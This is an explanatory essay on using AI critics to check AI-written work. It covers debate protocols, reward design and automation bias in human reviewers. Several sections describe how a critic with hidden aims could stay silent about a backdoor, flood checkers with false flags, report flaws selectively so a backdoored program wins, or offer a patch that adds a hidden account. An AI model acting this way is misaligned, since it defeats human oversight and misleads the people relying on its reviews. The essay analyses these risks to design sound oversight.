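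A similar problem seems to arise when models assess their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate AI verifier easily found flaws. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based on one researcher's experience, reports that AI systems often downplay or fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Neither source establishes that the models stay silent as part of a plan, but a model with such a plan could produce much the same reviews.

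### Why a critic's slips help and an author's don't

In the earlier thought experiment, the critic reports only the backdoors that a human might have planted. The post that proposed the experiment argues that people could sometimes catch such a critic, because language models choose their words partly at random and may occasionally make a mistake.

Suppose the author tries to put a backdoor in every hard program but slips 1% of the time and writes a clean one. Among 100 hard programs, about one has no backdoor, but the overseer can't tell which one, so the slip doesn't help.

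Now suppose that the critic slips, and 1% of its reviews of a program explain the backdoor. The overseer can ask for many reviews of the same program and check every explanation. It doesn't matter that the other reviews are silent, because one correct explanation is enough. If each review explains the flaw with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent reviews does so is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

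With $s = 0.01$, 299 reviews give a 95% chance of at least one explanation. If $s$ is only 0.001, the overseer needs 2,995.

This works only if convincing explanations of backdoors that don't exist are much rarer than one in 299. At a rate of one in 299, a sound program reviewed 299 times would receive one such explanation on average and have a 63% chance of receiving at least one. To wrongly condemn no more than 5% of sound programs, the overseer needs a rate below about one in 5,800. Even that may not be enough when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 programs contain a backdoor, the overseer would catch nine or ten of them but also condemn about 50 sound programs, so only about one accusation in six would be correct.

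The rate depends on the checker as well as the critic. If an explanation includes an input that is supposed to open the backdoor, testing that input exposes most false claims. People who judge explanations by reading them probably can't get close to one in 5,800. Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of misleading summaries to judge critiques that other labelers had submitted. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when the labelers had AI help, and 73% when they didn't. Both figures are far too low for a method that draws hundreds of critiques.

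Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models on mathematical and factual questions, and measured whether their justifications helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models and those with further training answered much more accurately, but their justifications were no more useful for spotting errors. The study tested arguments for an answer, not claims about a flaw, so the result only suggests what might happen with false flags.

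Checking can also take a lot of time. If a hostile critic fills every review with a plausible but false explanation, and each takes ten minutes to check, then checking 299 reviews of one program takes about 50 hours. The post acknowledges that the method might be very costly.

### Would a critic with its own aims slip?

The argument works only if the critic is somewhat inconsistent. A perfectly strategic critic would never mention a backdoor it wanted to keep hidden, so $s$ would be zero and no number of reviews would help.

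Uncertainty wouldn't make the critic slip up either. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a person planted a backdoor and will notice if the critic doesn't report it. The critic does best to decide whether a 20% risk is too high, and then to report the backdoor every time or never, rather than one time in five.

According to the post, language models are unlikely to be this consistent, and making them larger might not remove such slips, because the slips wouldn't measurably worsen performance on most tasks. This argument is reasonable, but we can't use it to estimate how often a given model would slip, and the 1% figure is only an illustration.

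Gekhman and colleagues found that in 9% of their questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A stricter count gave 7.2%. If the model had a 1% chance of giving the correct answer on each attempt, the chance of it never doing so in 1,000 attempts would be about 1 in 23,000 (our calculation). These models had no apparent motive to hide the answers. A critic may therefore have information about a flaw but almost never express it, even if it isn't trying to conceal anything.

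The calculation also assumes that the reviews are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Fresh runs of one model, with no memory of earlier runs, are statistically independent, but the critic may be more likely to reveal some backdoors than others. Suppose it has a 2% chance per review of explaining any backdoor in one half of the set, and never explains those in the other half. Its average is still 1%, but 299 reviews of each program would find only about half of the backdoors, not 95%.

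Shao and colleagues found that drawing more reviews from their verifier made it more likely to catch real flaws in proofs. They used up to 64 reviews per proof. That is plenty for a flaw the verifier explains in 10% of its reviews, but if it explains a flaw in only 1% of them, all 64 will miss it about 53% of the time.

Using critics from several companies may help, though less than it would if their errors were unrelated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took cases that a specialized judging model had got wrong with the most confidence and gave them to general language models. These models repeated the wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated. Some of these cases may have been matters of opinion, since human raters had disagreed about many of them.

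Finally, the critic must not be able to edit its review before the overseer reads it. Suppose it mentions the backdoor in 1% of its first drafts, then deletes 99% of those mentions. Only one review in 10,000 would still mention the backdoor, and the overseer would need about 30,000 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing a mention.

The post therefore recommends that overseers be able to read everything the AI writes, including drafts it discards. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and an overseer could treat a possible flaw mentioned there as a flag. This doesn't help if the critic decides to stay silent without writing about the flaw. An author and critic that share aims may both keep quiet about a flaw without communicating.

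### Flags raised in bad faith

A critic can also do harm by objecting in bad faith. It can hide one real objection among hundreds of false ones, and choose false ones that take especially long to check. Honest mistakes also use up the checker's time, but a hostile critic can keep raising the false objections that waste the most time.

A price on rejected flags discourages this. Suppose a critic gains $v$ when the checker upholds a flag and loses $c$ when the checker rejects it. If it expects the checker to uphold a flag with probability $p$, raising the flag pays only when

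$$p > \frac{c}{v+c}.$$

If the penalty for a rejected flag is three times the reward for an upheld one, the critic should raise only flags with at least a 75% chance of being upheld. This penalty also has a drawback for the user, because it gives the critic a reason not to report a real flaw that has a 60% chance of being upheld.

Penalizing false flags works only if the critic responds to rewards, but a fixed allowance of rejected flags limits the wasted time whatever the critic's goals. If the team stops reading after 20 rejected flags, and each takes half an hour to check, false flags can waste at most ten hours. Flags that the checker can't resolve should also use up some of the allowance. Otherwise a hostile critic could get around the limit by raising only objections that take too long to settle.

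Flags can also do harm when they're true. Suppose a team has to choose between two programs, one with a misspelled error message and the other with a backdoor. The critic reports only the spelling mistake. If the team chooses the program with fewer upheld flags, it picks the one with the backdoor.

The checker should therefore decide how much each flaw matters. McAleese and colleagues show why correctness and importance need separate ratings with two critiques of a program. One describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other contains only two minor quibbles, both correct. Ranking the critiques by how few false claims they make would favor the second.

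Adding up severity scores can also let many small flaws outweigh a serious one. Saunders and colleagues had labelers rate flaws as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. If a minor flaw counts as 1, a critical flaw counts as 8, so nine spelling mistakes would outweigh a backdoor. Comparing the most serious upheld flaw in each program is safer. The researchers compared answers this way when people saw eight critiques of each.

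It is risky to let an AI judge how serious a flaw is, even if it isn't acting in bad faith. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares AI judges' and clinicians' assessments of whether medical chatbots had left out anything important. Sometimes the AI identified an omission but dismissed it as clinically insignificant. Giving the AI worked examples increased the rate of this mistake by 27.3 percentage points with one scoring method and 12.8 with another.

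Even when its severity ratings are correct, a critic can choose which programs' flaws to reveal. Suppose ten programs each have one serious but fixable flaw, and one of them also has a backdoor that the normal review would miss. The critic reports the flaws in the other nine. All nine flags are correct and important, but if the team picks the only program without an upheld flag, it gets the backdoor every time. A random choice would pick that program one time in ten.

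The one-way gate doesn't prevent this. The program with the backdoor would have passed the normal review anyway, so the gate's guarantee still holds, but that program now wins because its rivals were removed. The team can avoid this by letting whoever wrote the other nine programs fix them and compete again on equal terms. It should also be free to choose none of the ten. Above all, it should not count the lack of flags against the tenth program in that program's favor.

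A critic can also propose a harmful repair. It might correctly report that a login routine mishandles an empty password, supply a failing input, and offer a patch that fixes the fault but adds a hidden account. The failing input proves only that the old code was wrong, but a busy programmer who has just confirmed the flaw may trust the patch too.

A team should therefore review every repair as new work, and preferably have someone other than the critic write it. It should also test more than the reported failure, since a harmful patch may fully fix that failure. Shao and colleagues' system has its verifier reassess repaired proofs instead of treating a proof as correct once an objection has been answered.

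Even an honest and accurate diagnosis often doesn't lead to a good repair. *LEDGE* (2026) studies systems in which a critic writes instructions for correcting a generated picture and an editing model carries them out. Even with ideal instructions, about 61% of the faulty pictures still failed an automatic test after editing. Snorkel AI (2025) reports that a cycle of self-criticism and revision cut a model's accuracy from 98% to 57% on visual tasks it had been doing well, but the source is a company blog post about only 50 tasks.

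The risk is larger when a critic's feedback trains the author instead of changing one program. The forum post *model driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* raises the possibility that a critic with hidden goals could pass them on to the author this way. It also notes that experiments at the time had found that training models on other models' feedback did more good than harm.

### Can rewards make critics report more?

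If a critic doesn't explain all the flaws it can detect, an obvious response is to reward it for each flaw that a checker upholds. The reward has to depend on the flaw itself, not just on whether the critic correctly judges the work to be faulty. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which examines language models that look for security vulnerabilities, points out that accuracy figures hide cases in which a model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

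Shao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a verifier to list the flaws in mathematical proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, they rewarded it for using the right format and for how close its score came to an expert's, so it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the flaws.

The researchers then trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on expert ratings of such reviews. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was

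$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}},$$

so a review with invented flaws earned little even if its score was right. The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the quality ratings and part of the training reward, however, so some of the improvement may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

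They also rewarded the model that writes proofs for admitting its own mistakes. Its reward, provided it follows the required format, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z.$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high when the model's own score agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier rates the model's self-assessment highly. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a model that scores the proof as perfect gets no reward, while one that scores it 0 and explains the flaw well gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1. Training therefore rewards the model most for fixing its mistakes, and rewards it more for reporting any that remain than for hiding them.

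The incentive reverses when the verifier misses the flaw. Suppose the verifier wrongly gives a bad proof a score of 1. If the model reports the flaw and scores its own proof 0, it disagrees completely with the verifier, so its $R_Z$ is 0 and its total reward is 0.76. It can get a reward of 1 by calling the proof perfect, so training rewards it for not reporting a flaw it may have noticed.

The same thing happens to a separate critic that earns rewards for upheld flags. If the checker recognizes a certain kind of flaw with probability $u$ when a critic reports it, the expected reward for a correct flag of that kind is

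$$u v - (1-u)c.$$

If the checker never recognizes a flaw, the critic's reward for reporting it is $-c$, where $c$ is the penalty that discourages false flags. Even an honest critic would learn to stop reporting such flaws, and it would learn this faster because of the penalty. Removing the penalty wouldn't help much, because the critic would still get no reward for reporting them.

A critic can still be rewarded for finding a kind of flaw that people don't yet know about, as long as the checker can recognize the flaw once it's explained. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People can't label which programs have it, so they can't directly train a model to detect it. But if a critic describes the vulnerability and a person confirms the description, the critic is rewarded and people learn about a new kind of flaw.

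If the checker can't, rewarding the author for work that survives criticism may make matters worse. Saunders and colleagues suggest, in a passage they label highly speculative, that an author trained this way could learn to produce work that looks good to people but isn't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even when no AI is trying to deceive anyone, systematic errors can go undetected if the task has no clear criteria and human judgment of it is systematically flawed. A critic trained on such judgments would learn the same mistakes.

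## What if the evidence for a flaw is itself too hard to check?

The checker could verify the flag about $n^2 + n + 41$ with one multiplication. Suppose the critic instead reports that step 212 of the proof misapplies a theorem from a field the checker has never studied, and gives a page of mathematics as evidence. The checker can't tell whether that page is right, so it can't resolve the flag. If all the critic's flags are like this, they don't help the checker, even if they are all correct.

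### Narrowing the dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for a human judge who can't follow the whole argument. One AI system makes a claim, another objects, and the first replies. They keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a point of disagreement small enough for the judge to settle.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which an AI author has written a large change to a program:

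1. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the calculation for that input and argues that the value is correct.
3. The critic disputes one step, where the function calls a library (ready-made code), and says that the library doesn't behave as the author claims.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

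A person can now look up the version number without reading the rest of the change. A mismatch would refute the author's defense but not prove the flaw, since the newer version may behave the same way. If the checker can run the function on the disputed input, the result is better evidence.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument and skips the hundreds of other steps the debaters might have discussed. This works only if each debater picks the opponent's weakest point. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to defend every point and the opponent needs to break only one. If so, a system trained to win debates should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

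Debate training rewards an author who survives the critic's attack, so a failed attack counts in the author's favor. A one-way gate can use debate to narrow a dispute without giving the author this credit, by treating a debate the critic loses like any other rejected flag.

### How far can a limited judge get?

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, gives a rough idea of how much debate could add. The theory treats the judge as a program that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters may have unlimited computing power.

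The judge can answer some questions alone, and these form the class P. For a question in NP, a "yes" answer has a short proof that the judge can check. For example, $41 \times 41$ proves that 1681 is a product of two smaller numbers. For a question in co-NP, a "no" answer has such a proof. For example, the answer to "Is $n^2 + n + 41$ prime for every $n$ up to a million?" is "no", and the proof is $n = 40$, which gives 1681. A flag with a witness is a proof of this second kind, because it shows that the answer to "Is the work correct?" is "no".

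Saunders and colleagues use these classes to compare ways of supervising AI. The table combines their comparison with the one by Irving and colleagues.

| What the judge gets | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Questions it can answer itself | P |
| A proposed answer with a proof | Questions whose "yes" or "no" has a checkable proof | NP, co-NP |
| An answer and one critic | Whether some answer exists that no valid objection defeats | $\Sigma_2^P$ |
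| A full debate | Anything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

With one critic, the judge only has to recognize a valid objection. If that objection is too hard to check, a second critic can object to it, and each further round lets the judge settle problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

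In symbols, the question with one critic is

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y),$$

where $H$ is the judge, $q$ the question, $x$ the author's answer and $y$ the critic's objection. The formula says that some answer survives every possible objection, which an untrusted critic's failure to find one can't establish. A one-way gate therefore gets only part of the theoretical result, namely that a valid objection rules out a particular answer.

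Irving and colleagues use prime counting to illustrate the power of longer debates. Suppose an author claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The author has to split the count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and the critic says which half is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Author's count | Author's split | Half the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 999 | 169 | 95 + 74 | Upper |
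| 500 to 999 | 74 | 37 + 37 | Upper |
| 750 to 999 | 37 | 18 + 19 | Upper |

After seven more splits, the author is claiming that a single number, say 917, is prime. The critic points out that it equals $7 \times 131$. The judge has had to check only some additions and one multiplication. About 40 splits would be enough for a count of the primes below a trillion.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. They assume that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes.

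### Both sides know of an error, but neither can find it

The critic in the prime-counting debate can count the primes in each half, so it always knows which half to dispute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what can go wrong when the critic lacks this ability. In debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

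Barnes and Christiano illustrate this problem with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be composite, though nobody knows its factors. A dishonest author claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is composite, so both know that at least one of the two claims is false. But the honest critic can't reliably tell which without factoring the number. They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge might see that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones than this example is.

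Their general recipe needs only simple logic. To defend a false conclusion $F$, the author picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can settle and makes two claims:

$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

Suppose a debater defends a false claim $F$ by splitting it into two claims that together imply $F$. Exactly one of the two is false, and neither debater knows which. The debater can then split each claim in a similar way, still leaving exactly one false claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

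The honest critic can say only that there is an error somewhere and that each claim has a small chance of being the false one. A dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is sound. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about the physics problems were long too. They partly wrote out two of these arguments. Less than half of each came to around 30 points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a point to decide it correctly.

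The one-way gate treats "there is an error in here somewhere" as a flag without a witness. Such a flag stays unresolved, so if the normal review accepts the argument, the error gets through. A critic can also attack sound work by supporting a false flag with a thousand claims, one of which is wrong but hard to find. If a team rejected all disputed work, a hostile critic could block any work it chose.

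Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it whenever its conclusion was wrong. The argument has to be either short enough to search or robust enough that only many errors together could overturn it.

### Two replies from theory

Researchers have developed a reply to each of these cases. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate* for arguments that the debaters can write out in full (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023). The debater making the argument has to present all of it in steps that a person could judge, so it can't keep inventing new subclaims later. The critic then points to a faulty step.

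They prove that the honest side can win with little more computation than it needs to solve the problem. The human judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long that computation is. If an AI drafts a contract, for example, a person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length. The proof also covers judges who sometimes give different answers to the same question.

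The drawback is that the author has to write everything down. For a large program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say, this means documentation so complete that it already answers every plausible objection. The fifty-page proof should suit the method well if each of its 400 steps is small enough to judge on its own.

Their own protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, is for arguments too large to write out. The *prover* defends a claim and the *estimator* assigns probabilities:

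1. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until human judgment settles the last one.

The prover earns more the further off the estimate is, but only if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose it offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an error it can't locate, and the estimator doesn't have to locate it either.

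Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover from profiting on average, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*. Stability means that if each subclaim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of changing from its true value, then

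$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong, and this gives $\rho = 4$.

The prover loses when a correct argument isn't stable, so the protocol errs by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. The definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which the paper's last three authors found and fixed.

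This method is little help with a long proof in which every step is essential. Suppose the prover splits a proof of 1,024 steps into halves, then quarters, and so on for ten rounds. The proof needs both halves at every split, so $\rho = 2$. The theorem guarantees the honest prover a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ after $d$ rounds, or 1/2,048 here. To keep a dishonest prover's gains below that, the estimator needs an amount of computation that grows with $2{,}048^2$, which is about four million (our calculation from the published bounds). Reading all 1,024 steps would take far less work. The method suits claims that rest on much overlapping evidence, such as a program's behavior on many tests.

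A team could use the protocol to settle flags by making the critic the prover, which would require it to support its accusation with a stable argument. An obfuscated accusation should then fail on average, much as it would with a sound checker.

Both results concern the best available strategies, which training may not find. Theorists are also studying protocols that replace the two competing AI systems with a single untrusted prover, as in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

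### Does debate help real judges?

Irving and colleagues' first experiment used a game with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for a digit it had named in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, so the judge didn't need to check whether the pixels it saw were real.

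Saunders and colleagues tested something closer to the proposal in 2022. They had a model critique pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading. Instead of a human judge, they used a score from a model trained to predict whether people would find a critique helpful. Picking the summary with the less convincing critique never worked as well as asking the model directly whether a summary had flaws, even when the model could choose the best of many critiques. They suspect that the helpfulness score favored nitpicks over serious objections, and they think debate may do better on tasks where people's direct judgments are less reliable.

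Results from 2023 and 2024 were more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters argued about stories and quoted passages as evidence. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this study and two from 2024 with AI debaters. In all three, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. In the 2024 studies, the same judge was also more accurate when the debaters were better.

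Comparing debate with a lone adviser is a weak test, because the adviser often argues for the wrong answer. A stricter test is whether the judge would have done as well without a debate. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

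This null result matters here because a critic and a checker usually read the same proof. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving debaters extra information as a substitute for greater skill, since AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people. But a debater who has read a story the judge hasn't can quote the decisive line, and success at that may not carry over to a debater who is better at mathematics and has to get the judge to follow an inference.

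Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but few measure whether the judge has identified the real flaw. The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* includes arguments that give the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, so that researchers can tell the two apart. Recchia and colleagues also warn that the gains from debate may shrink on harder problems. The 2023 study suggests a cautious fallback, close to the rule for a one-way gate, in which judges decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof.

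### When the flaw is something missing

Debate needs a statement to dispute, and an omission doesn't provide one. The seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in medical notes. Hospitals and clinics use AI "scribes" to draft a doctor's note from a consultation, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. A scribe can add something false, such as a physical examination during a telephone call, or leave something out, such as an allergy to an antibiotic.

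The researchers took notes they had checked against the transcript and altered them, removing a fact in 293 cases and adding or changing one in 202. They then tested eight designs of AI judge. When a note contained a false statement, the judges scored it below the unaltered version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. (These figures count a tie as half.)

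In practice, a judge sees one note and has nothing to compare it with. The researchers tried five remedies.

| Remedy | Result for omissions |
|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | Detection rose from 1–10% to 5–42%, but false alarms rose from 2–9% to 6–32% |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | Detection and false alarms both fell |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | About 4 more pairs in 100 in the right order |
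| Tell the judge explicitly to report omissions | Detection rose from 13% to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12% |
| Have a program rewrite the prompt repeatedly | No gain on notes it hadn't seen |

The explicit instruction helped most, but the false-alarm rate was 12%, above the 10% limit that Fox and colleagues had set. They argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to examine.

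Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking whether each one appears in the note worked better. A system that does this in separate stages flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt with the same instructions and room for the model to reason flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones. Both still failed when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else, for example when a finding was missing from the examination section but the conclusion still relied on it.

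With the list, a nurse can check a reported omission like any other flag. If the critic reports that the patient mentioned an allergy to clindamycin and the note doesn't, the nurse can find the line in the transcript and search the note for the word. But the nurse still learns little when the staged system flags nothing. If 20% of notes omit something important, a note the system doesn't flag still has a 16% chance of doing so (our calculation).

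The test probably understates what current judges can do. The eight designs ran on one model with its reasoning switched off, to match the cost and speed of typical deployments. With a model from another family, whose reasoning couldn't be switched off, one design caught about 20% of omissions with false alarms below 4%, though it was still far better at spotting false statements than omissions. The lead author works at Composo, and the study includes a judge that the authors use in their own product.

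Omissions aren't necessarily harder for people to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients missed most errors of both kinds, at about the same rate.

For a medical note, the critic can compile its list of required contents from a transcript. A research paper or business plan usually has no similar source, so someone first has to decide what it should contain. If both the author and that person overlook a requirement, checking each item on the list won't reveal the omission.

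### Taste and strategy

Sometimes people can't agree on what would count as a flaw. An AI critic may also be right that the third chapter of a novel drags, or that a company shouldn't build a second factory, without being able to show why. Saunders and colleagues note that people easily tell cats from dogs but would struggle to explain why a certain photo of a cat doesn't show a dog.

Debate can make this worse by rewarding whatever is easier to defend. Recchia and colleagues imagine an AI that has to name the most likely next word in a document. It may favor one word because of many patterns it can't describe, while there is a simple argument for a second word. An AI trained to win debates might learn to name the second word. Barnes and Christiano see the same problem with human experts, who are often justified in being 90% sure of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable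 time.

Flaws in some strategic judgments can be shown with evidence that people can check. If an AI recommends a move in Go, another AI can reply with a countermove, and the two can play to the end. Irving and colleagues point out that even a novice can then see who won. An estimate of how likely a factory is to lose money can't be checked this way, because nobody can build the factory ten times and count the losses.

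A debate can still separate the factual parts of such a question from the rest. In Irving and colleagues' example, one debater recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which the judge can check. If both trips are possible, the choice may come down to whether the traveler prefers beaches or mountains, and no further argument will settle it. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who successfully argues that a question has no clear answer. They also worry that judges may favor whatever they already believed.

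In the factory example, the checker can confirm the critic's claim that the budget leaves out the cost of a power connection, and the company can correct the budget. The critic's overall opinion that the factory is a mistake remains unresolved, however persuasive it sounds. If the directors cancel the project because of that opinion, they are trusting the critic's judgment, just as they would be if they built the factory because the critic approved of it.

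## Do reviewers relax when the critic flags nothing?

The one-way gate gives no weight to a critic's silence, but the people doing the normal review may still be reassured by it. Suppose a referee learns that an AI checked the fifty-page proof she is reviewing and flagged nothing. The journal has told her to read as closely as before, but she is tired and has seen the AI catch errors in other papers, so she may skim the last twenty pages without meaning to.

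*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to make errors of *commission*, where they follow wrong advice such as a false flag, and errors of *omission*, where they miss a problem the aid didn't flag. Testing every flag prevents most errors of commission, but not errors of omission.

The critic no longer benefits the journal if referees relax enough for their miss rate to rise from 40% to the 57% calculated earlier.

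### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Medical imaging offers a good test because researchers can use images in which they already know where the cancers are. Some radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Alberdi and colleagues that compared readers who had this software with readers who didn't. When the software failed to mark a cancer, readers without it recognized the cancer 46% of the time and readers with it only 21% of the time, so the miss rate was 54% without the software and 79% with it. If the journal's referees relaxed in the same proportion, their miss rate would rise from 40% to about 59% (40% × 79/54), and the journal would be slightly worse off with the critic than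 without it.

Bernstein and colleagues had six practicing radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had made the results up. They had labeled four X-rays showing lung cancer as "Normal."

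Without AI, the radiologists failed to recommend a scan in about 3% of their readings of these four X-rays. With the false "Normal", they failed in 21% to 33%. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, which left only 20 readings per session (five radiologists and four X-rays). The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the increase was statistically significant in all three sessions.

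Of the three sessions, the rate was lowest in the one where the supposed AI also drew a box around the suspicious area on every X-ray it called abnormal. The four mislabeled X-rays had no box, but the researchers suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the X-rays without boxes. This session always came last, so practice may also have helped.

Experience seems to protect people somewhat. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with doctors training in radiology. Misleading estimates from a language model nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced trainees did as well as before. But the false results in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment still misled fully qualified radiologists.

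For code and text, the experiments on AI critics described earlier give only hints. Saunders and colleagues' labelers found fewer flaws themselves when they saw the model's critiques, perhaps because they relaxed, or perhaps because the model had already listed the obvious ones.

### Do warnings or better timing help?

Psychologists at the University of Warwick tested several ways of presenting the software. Their participants had no medical training. The researchers pasted images of tumors onto normal mammograms and taught the participants to recognize the tumors.

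In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which showed a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20, and left 20 unmarked. Two experiments, with 20 people each, compared showing the marks from the start with showing them only after participants had given a first answer.

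| When people saw the marks | Cancers missed, % | Cancers missed with marks visible from the start, % |
|---|---|---|
| After a first answer, if they asked for them | 32 | 26 |
| After every first answer | 21 | 29 |

People who could choose whether to see the marks asked for them on only 34% of the images. As a result, they missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

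The large apparent benefit of giving a first answer and then always seeing the marks came from cancers with a misplaced mark. People missed more of the correctly marked cancers this way (11% compared with 6%), and the difference was not significant for unmarked cancers, the closest equivalent to flaws a critic leaves out. People also spent only about half a second on average on the second look, compared with a second and a quarter on the first.

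Warnings did even less to help people find unmarked cancers. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) ran three experiments with 40 people each, telling half of each group that the computer's marks were helpful and warning the other half about them. A mild warning, that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly, had no effect. A stronger warning, that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored, led people to miss fewer of the cancers with a misplaced mark when half of the images contained a cancer. When only a tenth did, which is closer to real screening, they missed about as many as the other group. The strong warning reduced false alarms at both rates but didn't significantly reduce misses of unmarked cancers at either.

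A mark may be easier to ignore than the lack of one. The wording of the all-clear also matters, according to *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024). In this study, 152 people searched for cancers with software that displayed a message beside the image instead of marking it. Some groups saw a message only when the software suspected a cancer. Other groups saw a message on every image, which read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the software had found nothing.

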